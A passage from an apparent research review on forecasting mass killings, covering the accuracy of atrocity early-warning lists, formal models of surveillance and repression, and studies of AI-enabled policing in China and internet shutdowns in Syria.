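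| Record of events | Countries affected | On the list | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 12 | 4 | 33% | 92% | 0.86 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Task Force | 2 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 0.96 |

Specificity is the share of countries without an onset that the forecasters left off the list. A figure around 90 percent is little evidence of skill, because the list named only 15 of 142 countries and a random list of the same length would score about 89 percent. Sensitivity is more informative, since a random list would catch only about 11 percent of onsets. But the 50 percent in the last row is based on only two countries. The list included the Central African Republic, where killing began in 2013, but missed Iraq.

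The UN figure may be slightly too low. Goldsmith and Butcher record a UN warning about Burundi in 2015, and Burundi was ninth on the list, but they leave Burundi out of their main score. With Burundi included, the list caught five of 13 countries, or 38 percent.

The timing weakens the result more, because all four of the Genocide Watch successes date from 2011 and the project did not publish its forecasts until August 2012. The forecasts used no data from after 2010, so the successes are still evidence that the model can identify dangerous countries, but nobody could have used the list to prevent those killings. The Central African Republic is a better example of the method's value. According to Goldsmith and Butcher, the International Crisis Group, which relies on country experts, began to signal serious concern only after the coup there in 2013.

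They also compared their list with the annual lists Harff and Gurr issued for 2011, 2013 and 2015. By the yearly counts, 7 of the 57 countries Harff and Gurr listed received a UN warning that year, or 12 percent, compared with 8 of 45, or 18 percent, for the Atrocity Forecasting Project. (The article gives Harff and Gurr 15 percent, apparently because of an error in adding up their false alarms.) The difference was not statistically significant.

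The project's next list, for 2016–20, seems to have done worse. South Sudan, Sudan and Iraq ranked highest, and Goldsmith and Butcher wrote that any genocidal killing in those years would probably occur in one or more of the 15 countries listed. The Early Warning Project has since recorded four onsets in the period, in Myanmar, the Philippines, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, none of which was on the list. The comparison is rough because the two projects define the events they forecast differently, and the Philippine killings of alleged drug users and dealers may not meet Harff's definition. Myanmar's absence is harder to excuse, because the campaign against the Rohingya began in 2016 and the previous list had ranked the country sixth.

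### Models that stop working

A model can pass a fair test and then lose its accuracy as the world changes. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined a well-known model of political instability that Goldstone and colleagues had published in 2010. Its most important warning sign was a partly democratic government divided by factions. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's accuracy had varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period on which the original study had tested the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies rather than partial democracies, did not account for all of the drop. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems.

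The risk of genocide shifted similarly. Hazlett estimated that, with a country's traits held constant, the chance of genocide beginning in a given year of crisis fell from about 3 percent in the mid-1970s to less than 0.5 percent in the 2000s. The passage of time made more difference than any trait in the model.

The Early Warning Project re-estimates its model every year with the newest data. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 over the backtest, which the project describes as steady. But each value pools about five years of data, which contain only about six onsets, so random variation could easily mask a real decline.

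Such drift matters for covert repression because the coefficients reflect how governments behaved in the past. One of the model's warning signs is political killing that leaders openly approve of. If governments with good surveillance begin to arrest opponents quietly instead, some of them will still go on to mass killing, but the usual sign will not appear first. The model will then underestimate the danger even if every input is accurate.

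Re-estimating the model each year would correct this only slowly. If five such onsets occurred over the next few years, they would make up only about one in eight of the onsets since 1994, and the training data also include cases going back to 1960. Re-estimation would not help with onsets that stayed secret, because they would not be in the data.

### The record since 2015

The Early Warning Project recorded seven onsets between 2015 and 2023. The ranks below for the first three come from a top 30 list for state-led killing that Giving Compass, a site for donors, reproduced. The list is from the years when the project used its original three-model system, but it is undated, so it may not predate all three onsets.

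| Onset | Killers and victims | Year recorded | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2015 | State forces; Oromo civilians | By 2020 | 15th in the early list |
| Myanmar, 2016 | State forces; Rohingya | By 2020 | 3rd in the early list |
| Philippines, 2016 | State forces; people accused of using or selling drugs | By 2020 | Outside the early top 30 |
| Burkina Faso, 2019 | Islamist groups; civilians seen as pro-government | 2024 | 29th in 2023–24 |
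| Ethiopia, 2020 | State and Eritrean forces; Tigrayans | 2022 | Top ten, by the project's later account |
| Myanmar, 2021 | State forces; suspected opponents of the junta | 2022 | Near the top for several years |
| Sudan, 2023 | Rapid Support Forces; non-Arab civilians in Darfur | 2024 | Top ten for several years |

Five of the seven count as successes for the top 30, the Philippines was a miss, and whether Burkina Faso counts depends on the date used. Five out of seven is 71 percent, a little better than in the backtest, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. The successes in Myanmar (both times), Tigray and Sudan are also less surprising because another mass killing was already under way, so outsiders had reason to worry without a model. A warning would have been more useful in the Philippines and Burkina Faso.

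The score for the Burkina Faso forecast depends on which year counts as the onset. Islamist groups killed more than 1,200 civilians there in 2023. The project then dated the onset back to 2019, because it starts an episode in the first year with more than 100 deaths. The forecast was a narrow success when scored against the year the killing reached 1,000. Scoring it against 2019 would require the lists from before that year.

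The same practice can make backtests look better than live forecasts. A backtest run today would use data showing a mass killing in progress in Burkina Faso from 2019, information the live forecasts lacked until the 2024–25 list. Specialists who score past years may also know about massacres that were secret at the time.

Syria was not in the top 30 of the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 list, which used data from before the fall of Bashar al-Assad. In March 2025, clashes between Assad loyalists and government forces led to the deaths of more than 1,000 people, mostly from the Alawite minority, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. If the project rules that this was a new mass killing, Syria will count as a miss for that list. Syria ranks 20th on the 2025–26 list.

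*Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Akinwotu, 2026) reports, using UCDP data, that massacres in the Darfur city of El Fasher helped push one-sided violence in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide in 1994. The Early Warning Project had ranked Sudan second for 2024–25, but the massacres may not affect its model's accuracy score. The project already counts the Rapid Support Forces' killing of non-Arab civilians in Darfur as an episode that began in 2023, so it would probably treat El Fasher as a continuation of that episode.

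The Early Warning Project's 2025–26 list ranks Iran 15th and China 27th, compared with 15th and 26th a year earlier. An onset in either country would count as a success for the top 30, but China is close to the cutoff, and gaps in data from Xinjiang make its rank less certain. North Korea, where data are also thin, is not in the top 30, even though the project records a state-led mass killing there as continuing since 1948. South Sudan, which jumped into the top 30 in the previous edition, has dropped out.

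The 2025–26 window closes at the end of 2026, but a reliable score will take longer because the project can take more than a year to record an onset, as it did with the 2021 onset in Myanmar and the 2023 onset in Sudan.

VIEWS forecasts numbers of deaths, so it has to be tested differently. PRIO has published VIEWS estimates alongside recorded battle deaths, rounded to the nearest hundred. Such comparisons show how large an error was, which a top-30 list cannot do. But if the recorded deaths are an undercount, an accurate forecast can look too high.

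### Atrocities that nobody recorded

In all these tests, a mass killing that stays secret in a low-ranked country counts as a correct negative. The Early Warning Project's rules make this more likely, because staff presume that no new mass killing has begun when the evidence is in doubt. This is a sensible guard against false entries, but it also lets a government keep a killing out of the data by creating enough doubt.

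Secrecy can also make a model look worse than it is. If a hidden mass killing takes place in a country that the model had flagged, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Suppose that five mass killings since 1994 went undetected. The list's true sensitivity in the 2020 backtest would be 55 percent (21 of 38) if all five happened outside the top 30 and 68 percent (26 of 38) if all five happened inside it, compared with 64 percent when they are left out. Nobody can tell from the published scores which figure is closer to the truth.

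The war in Tigray shows that a mass killing can be recorded despite a communications blackout. The Ethiopian government cut communications and restricted journalists and aid workers, according to the Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2022), but the project still recorded the onset within two years. By then investigators had fully documented 2,696 killings of civilians by Ethiopian and Eritrean forces between November 2020 and November 2021. Estimates of total deaths from the war and the famine it caused reached 465,000. If the blackout had also hidden two-thirds of the documented killings, fewer than 1,000 would have remained, and the project would have had to rely on looser estimates or presume that no new mass killing had begun.

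## Formal theory of surveillance and state violence

Backtests cannot show how well forecasts of mass killing would work when a government has AI surveillance, because most mass killings on record predate such systems. Political scientists have modelled how governments behave when they know little about their opponents, and how that behaviour changes when they can learn more. These models offer some guidance, but they support two opposite predictions about mass killing, and most of them do not include it.

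### Killing as a substitute for information

In a guerrilla war, soldiers often cannot tell insurgents and their helpers from everyone else. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) distinguishes selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes people for where they live or whom they are related to. Selective violence requires names, which armies usually get from neighbours who inform. Indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources, so armies tend to use it where resources and information are scarce.

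Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence usually backfires. If soldiers burn a village whether or not its people helped the rebels, loyalty doesn't protect the villagers, and some will be safer with the rebels. The main exception is a very unequal conflict, in which the victims have no strong rival force to turn to.

How much an army learns from civilians about its enemies depends on how firmly it controls an area. Where neither side dominates, people are afraid to inform because the other side may take revenge. Where one side has complete control, it receives plenty of information but has few active enemies left to punish. Kalyvas therefore expects selective violence mainly where one side is dominant but not yet secure. Cameras and intercepted messages could supply some of the information that frightened civilians withhold, which would let an army kill selectively in contested areas too.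 Better information might therefore increase selective killing at first and reduce it only later.

Valentino's *Final Solutions* studies killings of at least 50,000 people within five years, covering communist mass killings, ethnic genocides and campaigns against guerrillas. According to Stanton's review, also titled *Final Solutions*, the book argues that mass killing is a rational choice by elites who feel threatened. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) tested part of this argument in *Draining the Sea*, using 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000, and found strong evidence that governments often used mass killing as a calculated strategy against major guerrilla insurgencies. Guerrillas rely on civilians for supplies, so a government that cannot find the fighters can attack the civilians who supply them.

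A shortage of information explains attacks on civilians in counter-guerrilla campaigns better than it explains ethnic genocide. A government that could identify the guerrillas would have less reason to attack whole villages. In a genocide, the perpetrators want to kill people because they belong to a group, and identity papers or neighbours often reveal who belongs. Better surveillance would only help them find the people they had missed. Kalyvas's theory does not cover genocide, because it concerns violence meant to control a population and not to annihilate it.

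### Stopping opposition before it organises

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a contest between an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression. At the same time the group chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group before it can organise. If that fails, G(p) is the chance that the group brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

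[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Each side gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, minus the burden of its effort. Better digital technology, t, reduces that burden for both sides, since activists can use phones to coordinate and police can track them through the same phones.

The main result is that preventive repression always increases with t, because repression becomes easier and the government expects a more capable opposition. The effect on the opposition could be positive or negative, because organising becomes easier but more likely to fail.

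In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, S(r) = r and G(p) = p. The government's effort r costs r²/(2t), and the opposition's effort p costs p²/(2t). Each side increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain from it, which gives r = tp for the government and p = t(1 − r) for the opposition. Solving these equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²).

| Technology (t) | Preventive repression (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance the group organises | Chance the government falls |
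|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 94% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 80% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 10% | 3% |

As technology improves, the chance that the government falls rises until t reaches about 0.58, then declines. The units of t are arbitrary, so we cannot use the example to determine which side of the peak any real country is on. Dragu and Lupu also analyse technology that helps only the government, and give automated facial recognition as an example. In that version, the chance that the government falls declines steadily.

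The government in this model chooses only how much effort to put into prevention, and cannot commit mass killing. Dragu and Lupu explain that atrocities tend to happen after dissent has mobilised, and suggest that better prevention may partly explain the decline in violent abuses. Forecasting mass killing from their model requires a further assumption, such as that a fixed share of organised challenges ends in mass killing. Under that assumption, an increase in t from 1 to 2 would cut mass killing by 60 percent, because the chance that a group organises drops from 50 to 20 percent.

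Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, give a verbal rather than mathematical reason to doubt that the share would stay fixed. They argue that groups that mobilise despite preventive repression are more determined than those that gave up, and that a government has no obvious best response to them. Because repression has already failed once, the government may try something harsher or make concessions. If these groups were two and a half times as likely to provoke a mass killing, the 60 percent reduction would disappear.

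Ritter and Conrad tested their argument on daily records of dissent and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012. They used rainfall to isolate the effect of dissent, reasoning that rain keeps protesters at home but does not change a government's orders. In democracies, where governments find it harder to repress in advance, each additional dissent event led to about 0.27 more repression events. In non-democracies the estimate was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

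The test does not measure preventive repression directly and uses the lack of democracy as a stand-in. Its two rainfall measures also predicted dissent in opposite directions, and those directions reversed between democracies and non-democracies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rain simply keeps people indoors. Even without the rainfall evidence, a count of crackdowns understates how much dissent a government has suppressed.

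### Rulers who would rather look competent

A ruler may also avoid violence because it makes him look bad. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman 2020) models a society in which citizens cannot see whether their leader is competent. They judge from their living standards, state propaganda, and what a small, well-informed elite tells them through independent media. If they decide he is incompetent, they overthrow him. The leader can spend money on propaganda, censorship, bribes for the elite, or police to put down uprisings, but all of this spending lowers the public's living standards.

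The type of regime depends on the size of the informed elite. Informational autocracy, in which the ruler survives mainly by manipulating what people believe, replaces violent dictatorship once this elite is large enough. Democracy follows when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor. If AI made censorship cheaper, a ruler could keep a larger informed elite quiet and delay democracy without more violence.

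*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) reports that among authoritarian leaders who held power for at least five years, 62 percent of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The annual rate of state-led mass killing among non-democracies fell from a peak of 33 percent in 1992 to 12 percent in 2013. The paper also cites research on 46 crackdowns on unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011, each of which killed more than 25 people. The killing set off further mobilisation in 30 percent of cases and defections from the security forces in 17 percent, so rulers have practical reasons to avoid it.

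Some of the decline could be due to concealment. Guriev and Treisman argue that human rights monitoring has improved, so recent figures should be more complete and the true decline may be larger. But they also find that modern autocrats try harder to hide the killings they commit, which would make the decline look larger than it is. Ten assassinations are easier to hide than a thousand deaths, so concealment probably affects the count of political killings more than the count of mass killings.

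The theory's exception for war is a bigger problem for forecasters. Guriev and Treisman accept that informational autocrats may use considerable violence against ethnic insurgencies and in civil wars, where much mass killing takes place. Rulers can also return to open repression. Guriev and Treisman say this may have happened in Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt, when the government detained tens of thousands of people.

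### How many people a government needs

Dragu and Lupu treat the government as a single actor, but rulers depend on people who may disobey. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model a ruler and the security agency that handles prevention. The agency can pursue its own interests through politics, by demanding a larger share of power, or through corruption, by taking money at no direct cost to the ruler. Surprisingly, both sides do better when corruption is impossible, and the ruler is more likely to survive, because corruption distracts the agency from looking for threats.

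Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) show in *Strength in Numbers?* that where corruption and similar problems are worse, higher security spending can go with a weaker capacity to repress, so a large police budget is an unreliable sign of how well a government can repress. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) models local officials who must balance their own views of a protest against the central government's orders. Their local connections make them more effective at repression but also make it easier for them to defy orders.

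AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on clerks and informers, who might take bribes, warn a friend or talk to a journalist. Dragu and Lupu point out that a government could not afford to listen to everyone's landline calls but can search digital messages cheaply. A search program replaces some of the clerks and informers, which is the basis for the argument that AI lowers the number of perpetrators a mass killing requires.

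An operation with fewer participants could be much easier to keep secret, which could mean fewer warnings. If each participant has an independent 0.1 percent chance of exposing the operation, the chance that nobody does so is less than 1 percent with 5,000 participants (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) and 61 percent with 500. These numbers are only illustrative, because real participants influence one another.

It is less clear that AI would make mass killing more feasible. Valentino argues that small groups instigated and organised past mass killings, and that prevention should focus on removing such groups from power. If a small group was usually enough, a shortage of willing killers may seldom have prevented a mass killing. Surveillance also saves labour mainly in finding victims. A government would still need people to guard prisoners, drive trucks and bury bodies unless it had autonomous weapons or other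 machines to do this work, which none of these models include.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction, which can be called selective control, is that better surveillance reduces mass killing because a government that can find its opponents will arrest or intimidate them and leave their neighbours alone. A forecast of low mass-killing risk would then be correct, but it would not measure the repression that had replaced the killing.

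The other possibility is that surveillance makes it easier to eliminate a group, because fewer people have to take part and the victims cannot organise or flee. A forecast of low risk would then be wrong. Surveillance could also remove the main reason Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence to backfire, since survivors will struggle to join the government's enemies if it can track them.

Selective control assumes that the ruler wants obedience and does not see the group's existence as the threat. It also assumes that earlier governments killed indiscriminately because they lacked information, that open killing seriously disadvantages the ruler, and that surveillance identifies the right people. The last assumption is hard to meet. Suppose 10,000 people in a region of one million help an insurgency. A system that flags 90 percent of the helpers and 5 percent of everyone else will flag 9,000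 helpers and 49,500 other people, so about 85 percent of the people it flags will not be helpers.

Even an accurate system might not prevent a mass killing. If the error rate for non-helpers fell to 0.1 percent, the system would flag 9,000 helpers and 990 other people. An army that killed them all would kill nearly 10,000 people, most of them probably civilians. The Philippine drug killings show that killings of individual suspects can add up to a mass killing. Selective control therefore prevents mass killing only if we also assume the government will detain or frighten the people it identifies rather than kill them in large numbers.

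The prediction that surveillance leads to mass killing by making it easier holds only if the ruler regards the group itself as the threat, and if labour, resistance or flight had been holding the government back. The ruler must also be able to hide the killing or not fear the reaction. This and the prediction of selective control could both hold in the same country at different times. A government might use surveillance for selective control for years, then turn to mass killing after it loses a war or a more extreme leader takes over, with the cameras and lists already in place.

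None of the models derives what outsiders would see before an onset, but their logic suggests the following.

| Sign | Selective control | Cheaper destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | Rare, because police stop organisers early | Rare, above all in the targeted group |
| Arrests | Known activists, often briefly or on non-political charges | Many members of one group, including people with no history of dissent |
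| Killings | Few and deniable | Few until the onset, then a rapid increase |
| Refugees | A small flow of activists and journalists | Little flight despite growing danger, because the government blocks departures |

The entries for selective control draw partly on Guriev and Treisman, who describe rulers encouraging opponents to emigrate, holding dissidents for a few days at a time, and charging them with offences such as corruption or illegal elk hunting.

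Levels of protest and killing would do little to show which prediction was correct, because both predictions imply that these levels stay low. Suppose an analyst thinks selective control is nine times as likely as easier destruction in some country. A year without protests or killings should leave those odds at about 9 to 1. If police then begin to arrest people by ethnicity, and the analyst judges such arrests five times as likely under easier destruction, the odds drop to 9 to 5 and the probability of easier destruction rises from 10 to 36 percent. The arrests would still not prove that killing was coming. In Xinjiang, China detained Uyghurs en masse without documented killing on anything like the same scale.

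## Statistical studies of digital surveillance and repression

Researchers have tested parts of these theories against records of arrests, protests and killings, mainly from China and Syria. The results broadly support the claim that better information makes repression more selective, but they are much weaker evidence about mass killing. The Chinese studies do not measure killing, and the Syrian ones cover a country where a mass killing was already under way.

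### Arrests in Chinese counties

People who fear punishment hide their opposition, so a dictator often cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that such a ruler has to buy off everyone, for instance with welfare spending. If surveillance reveals the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Surveillance should therefore increase arrests and reduce spending on public benefits.

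To test the effects of digital surveillance, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures, each made up of several counties, had finished this phase by 2005, while some 280 others had not. A second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

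The study relies on a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

The subtraction removes any constant difference between the two groups and any change that affects all counties equally. The result is correct only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the systems. Their trends were similar before the systems arrived.

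Security spending rose 11.6 percent more in counties with the first-phase system than in other counties. When Xu controlled for each county's spending in the previous year instead, the estimate was 3.6 percent. The true effect probably lies between the two. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the system was in place. The shortfall in public benefits was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so that spending alone does not explain it.

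In the camera pilot counties, police detained about 0.095 more political prisoners per county per year, or roughly 60 more a year across all the pilots. The average was only 0.13 per county, so the relative increase was more than 70 percent. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common.

The spending result has some weaknesses. Xu used Ministry of Public Security awards for excellent work to infer which prefectures had finished the first phase, but an ambitious police department might win both an award and a bigger budget. The spending data end in 2007, two years after the first systems were complete, and include the cost of fighting ordinary crime.

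The prisoner data come from lists compiled by human rights groups, which omit unreported cases. Xu points out that governments have reason to publicise a few representative arrests and conceal the rest. If surveillance made arrests more frequent and also less likely to be reported, the true increase was larger than the estimate.

The camera network gained facial recognition only later, so most of the effect the study measures comes from databases and ordinary cameras rather than AI.

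By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the others. The police may have already jailed most active dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from the cameras, and the data cannot distinguish the two. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring also makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday life, but less so as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. For forecasters, a fall in political arrests a few years after a surveillance system arrives does not necessarily mean that the government has relaxed its control.

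### Facial recognition and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied AI more directly in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, an automated database of events in the news. The episodes included protests, political demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. They then identified about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and makers of facial-recognition software, out of nearly three million government contracts.

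When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), it led the police to increase their purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

Because police buy AI where they have had trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this with weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but which no police force controls. They asked whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more AI. Their main estimate implies that

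effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is a prefecture's stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average, and all the other quantities are in standard deviations too. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.92. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average it is 0.69, about a quarter less. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by at least half.

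Cameras alone made no clear difference to unrest. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result is probably not just due to some local governments being more modern or better run. Xu found more arrests after ordinary cameras were installed, so a government may not need AI to detain more dissidents. But AI does seem to help prevent further protests.

The weather test is weaker than it sounds because weather by itself hardly predicted unrest. The measure worked only when weather was combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The finding may therefore be that prefectures with more AI are less likely to join a national wave of protest. The AI purchases were also not random, despite the study's checks.

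A bigger concern is that GDELT counts news reports, so a fall in recorded unrest could mean fewer protests or less reporting. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in sensitivity. But *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) compared GDELT with a specialist's list of Chinese protests over two years and found none of them in GDELT.

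The study also covers Xinjiang poorly because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts there. The data on purchases are therefore among the least complete for the region that raises the gravest questions about AI and atrocity.

Two further findings matter for countries at risk of mass killing. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits did desk work. This supports the argument that AI lets a government repress with fewer people, at least in routine policing. Companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Purchases by Chinese police may therefore be helping these companies supply other governments.

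### Internet access and killing in Syria

When a government at war leaves the internet on, its security services can read messages and find particular people. Cutting access makes it harder for opponents to organise, but it also deprives the security services of that information. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, therefore expected killings in Syria to be more targeted where people could get online and more indiscriminate where they could not.

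Gohdes used machine learning to classify more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government as targeted or untargeted, and compared the results with internet access in each region. Targeted killings made up a larger share where access was better, as the theory predicted, particularly in areas that the government did not fully control. The study does not show that the Syrian government itself used AI.

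In a conference talk, Gohdes (2014) gave an early estimate that about one in four killings were targeted where the internet was fully accessible. About three-quarters were therefore untargeted even under the best conditions for surveillance. A region can also have both a higher targeted share and more deaths. For example, a region with 250 targeted killings out of 1,000 has a higher share than one with 50 out of 500, and twice as many deaths.

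Internet access may also not have caused the difference. The government may have cut connections in places it had already decided to bombard, or the bombardment may have destroyed the lines. In both cases, indiscriminate killing and poor access would occur together even if a lack of intelligence did not contribute to the killing.

Gohdes had earlier compared daily documented killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013 (Myers West 2015, *Syria*). State violence rose sharply when the internet went down.

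The Syrian government may not have caused every outage. Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, blamed one in late 2012 on a failed American attempt to break into the Syrian network. Gohdes told the digital rights group EFF in an interview that excluding that outage did not seem to change the result.

The Syrian outages seem to have concealed killings poorly. If that had been their main effect, documented deaths should have fallen, even allowing for deaths that nobody recorded. But people in Syria kept documenting deaths throughout the war, and a country with fewer people doing this could appear much less violent during a blackout.

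These results show that killing accompanied the shutdowns, but not that the shutdowns came early enough to give useful warning. A shutdown could still alert outsiders, who can detect a national outage from abroad almost at once. But it would be a poor basis for a forecast two years ahead, and it would produce many false alarms because governments also cut the internet during protests that do not end in mass killing. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes treats surveillance and shutdowns as parts of the same repressive toolkit, in which surveillance supports targeted violence and restrictions on access tend to accompany mass repression.

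Surveillance can also change what outsiders read online. In *Civilian Behavior on Social Media During Civil War*, Gohdes and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) followed social media users in Aleppo. After the government retook the city, only users who had disclosed their location posted more content favourable to Assad, which suggests they were acting out of fear rather than a change of heart. An analyst who took the posts at face value would have concluded that the government was becoming more popular.

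### Switching to less visible abuse

Governments might also choose methods because outsiders are less likely to notice them. The closest test of this is Payne and Abouharb's *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015), which studies the treaty's effects. The Covenant guarantees liberty and security, and the United Nations monitors its members. Abouharb writes in The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise* that, in their study, governments that had joined the treaty were more likely than others to switch from openly killing opponents to making them disappear.

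Disappearances often leave no body and no witnesses, so leaders can deny involvement and point to their improved record on killings. Abouharb therefore warns that a fall in recorded killings may reflect only a switch to disappearances.

The apparent switch could also result from closer monitoring. Governments choose whether to join a treaty, and joining brings more scrutiny. Monitors may then discover disappearances that they would previously have missed, even if the government has changed nothing. The number of countries with at least 50 disappearances a year rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015, according to The Conversation, but better recording could also explain some of that increase.

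If governments do switch, the record of mass killings could change substantially. Suppose a government kills 1,200 civilians from one group in a year, and 500 of them vanish. Investigators can confirm only 700 deaths, which may be too few for the Early Warning Project to record an onset.

Andirin and colleagues looked for a similar incentive in how governments deal with protest. They distinguish preventing protests from suppressing them with force or arrests once people are on the streets. Zimbabwe did both. In 2011 the police arrested the organisers of a planned march, which did not take place, and the United States only expressed concern. In 2018 soldiers fired on crowds in front of cameras, and the United States imposed new sanctions.

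Andirin and colleagues used the predictability of protests to infer whether governments were preventing them. A government intent on prevention will block any protest it sees coming, so only unexpected protests take place. The researchers' data were alerts for 2010 to 2019 from Crisis24, a company that warns business travellers about trouble. A country scored 0 for a month if the alerts had announced at least one protest in advance, and 1 otherwise.

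The index matched events in Thailand well. It rose under the martial law of 2014–15 and returned to high levels at times after martial law formally ended, when restrictions on protest continued. But a country where nobody wants to protest also scores 1, so the score is only an upper limit on how preventive a government is. Crisis24 also misses many protests. In Iran, its alerts matched only 24 percent of the protests on a specialist's list for large cities.

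Across all countries, suppression predicted new sanctions, but prevention did not. A government that wants to avoid sanctions therefore has a reason to arrest organisers early rather than shoot protesters later. This finding does not show that any government switched for that reason. Andirin and colleagues also found that prevention increased when higher export prices gave governments more money, while suppression did not. If a lack of money had limited prevention, AI that makes prevention cheaper could also increase it, though the study did not test this.

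Public criticism of particular abuses, known as naming and shaming, might push governments in the same direction. The April 2026 conference paper *Patterns of Civilian Victimization in Response to International Human Rights Condemnation* examines this in Myanmar. It combines regional data on condemnation and attacks on civilians with a measure of how closely nongovernmental organisations were monitoring each area, which can help separate a real change in tactics from a change in what monitors record.

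### From arrests and protests to mass killing

Some of the signals in these studies rise as surveillance or scrutiny increases and others fall, with different consequences for a forecast.

| Signal | Direction | Likely effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Police purchases of facial recognition | Up after unrest | None in the Early Warning Project's model, which has no such input |
| Political detentions | Up for some years, then back to the level elsewhere | Higher risk only if specialists learn of them |
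| Disappearances | Up relative to open killings | Lower risk if the deaths go uncounted |
| Killing during internet shutdowns | Up | Higher short-term risk if reports get out |
| Recorded unrest | Down where police have more AI | Lower risk in systems that use event data |
| Criticism of the government online | Probably down where users can be located | Lower risk in systems that read social media |

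Only the purchases and the fall in recorded unrest are clearly linked to AI. Older methods could account for the other changes.

A drop in protest does not imply that mass killing has also become less likely. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships, where large-scale indiscriminate repression is rare, and accepts that a regime close to collapse may resort to it. The theory therefore does not cover the wars and regime collapses that preceded nearly every case on Harff's list.

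The method used to study China also cannot detect the effect of a decision by national leaders that applies to the whole country, because it compares places with one another and removes any change that occurs everywhere at once. Mass killing often depends on such decisions. The security budgets that Xu analysed exclude the army and the paramilitary police, the forces most likely to carry out a large massacre.

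A direct test of whether AI surveillance affects the risk of mass killing would need far more cases than exist. Suppose 30 governments adopt AI surveillance and researchers follow them for five years, giving 150 country-years. At the usual rate of 1.4 percent a year, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the 30 countries has a new mass killing. If AI halved the risk, that chance would be 35 percent. Five years with no new mass killings would therefore be only about three times as likely if AI halved the risk as if it had no effect. Governments that had learned to hide their killings would also produce the same record.

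## Measurement studies of what reports miss

For a killing to enter a dataset, a witness has to get word out, a journalist or human rights group has to believe it, an editor has to publish it, and a coder has to turn the text into a date, a place and a number of deaths. If 80 percent of the killings that reach each step get through it, only 41 percent end up in the data. Researchers try to find out how many killings are missing by comparing the reports with a second record of the same violence, or by estimating what both records missed.

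### News reports and military records

*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared international news reports with a military dataset covering almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the news.

Uneven reporting can produce false findings. Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks, and news outlets report 60 in the district with phone coverage and 30 in the one without. A researcher who relies on those reports will conclude that phone coverage doubles the violence. Weidmann found an error of this kind in Afghanistan, where news reports suggested that phone coverage increased insurgent violence but military records showed no effect.

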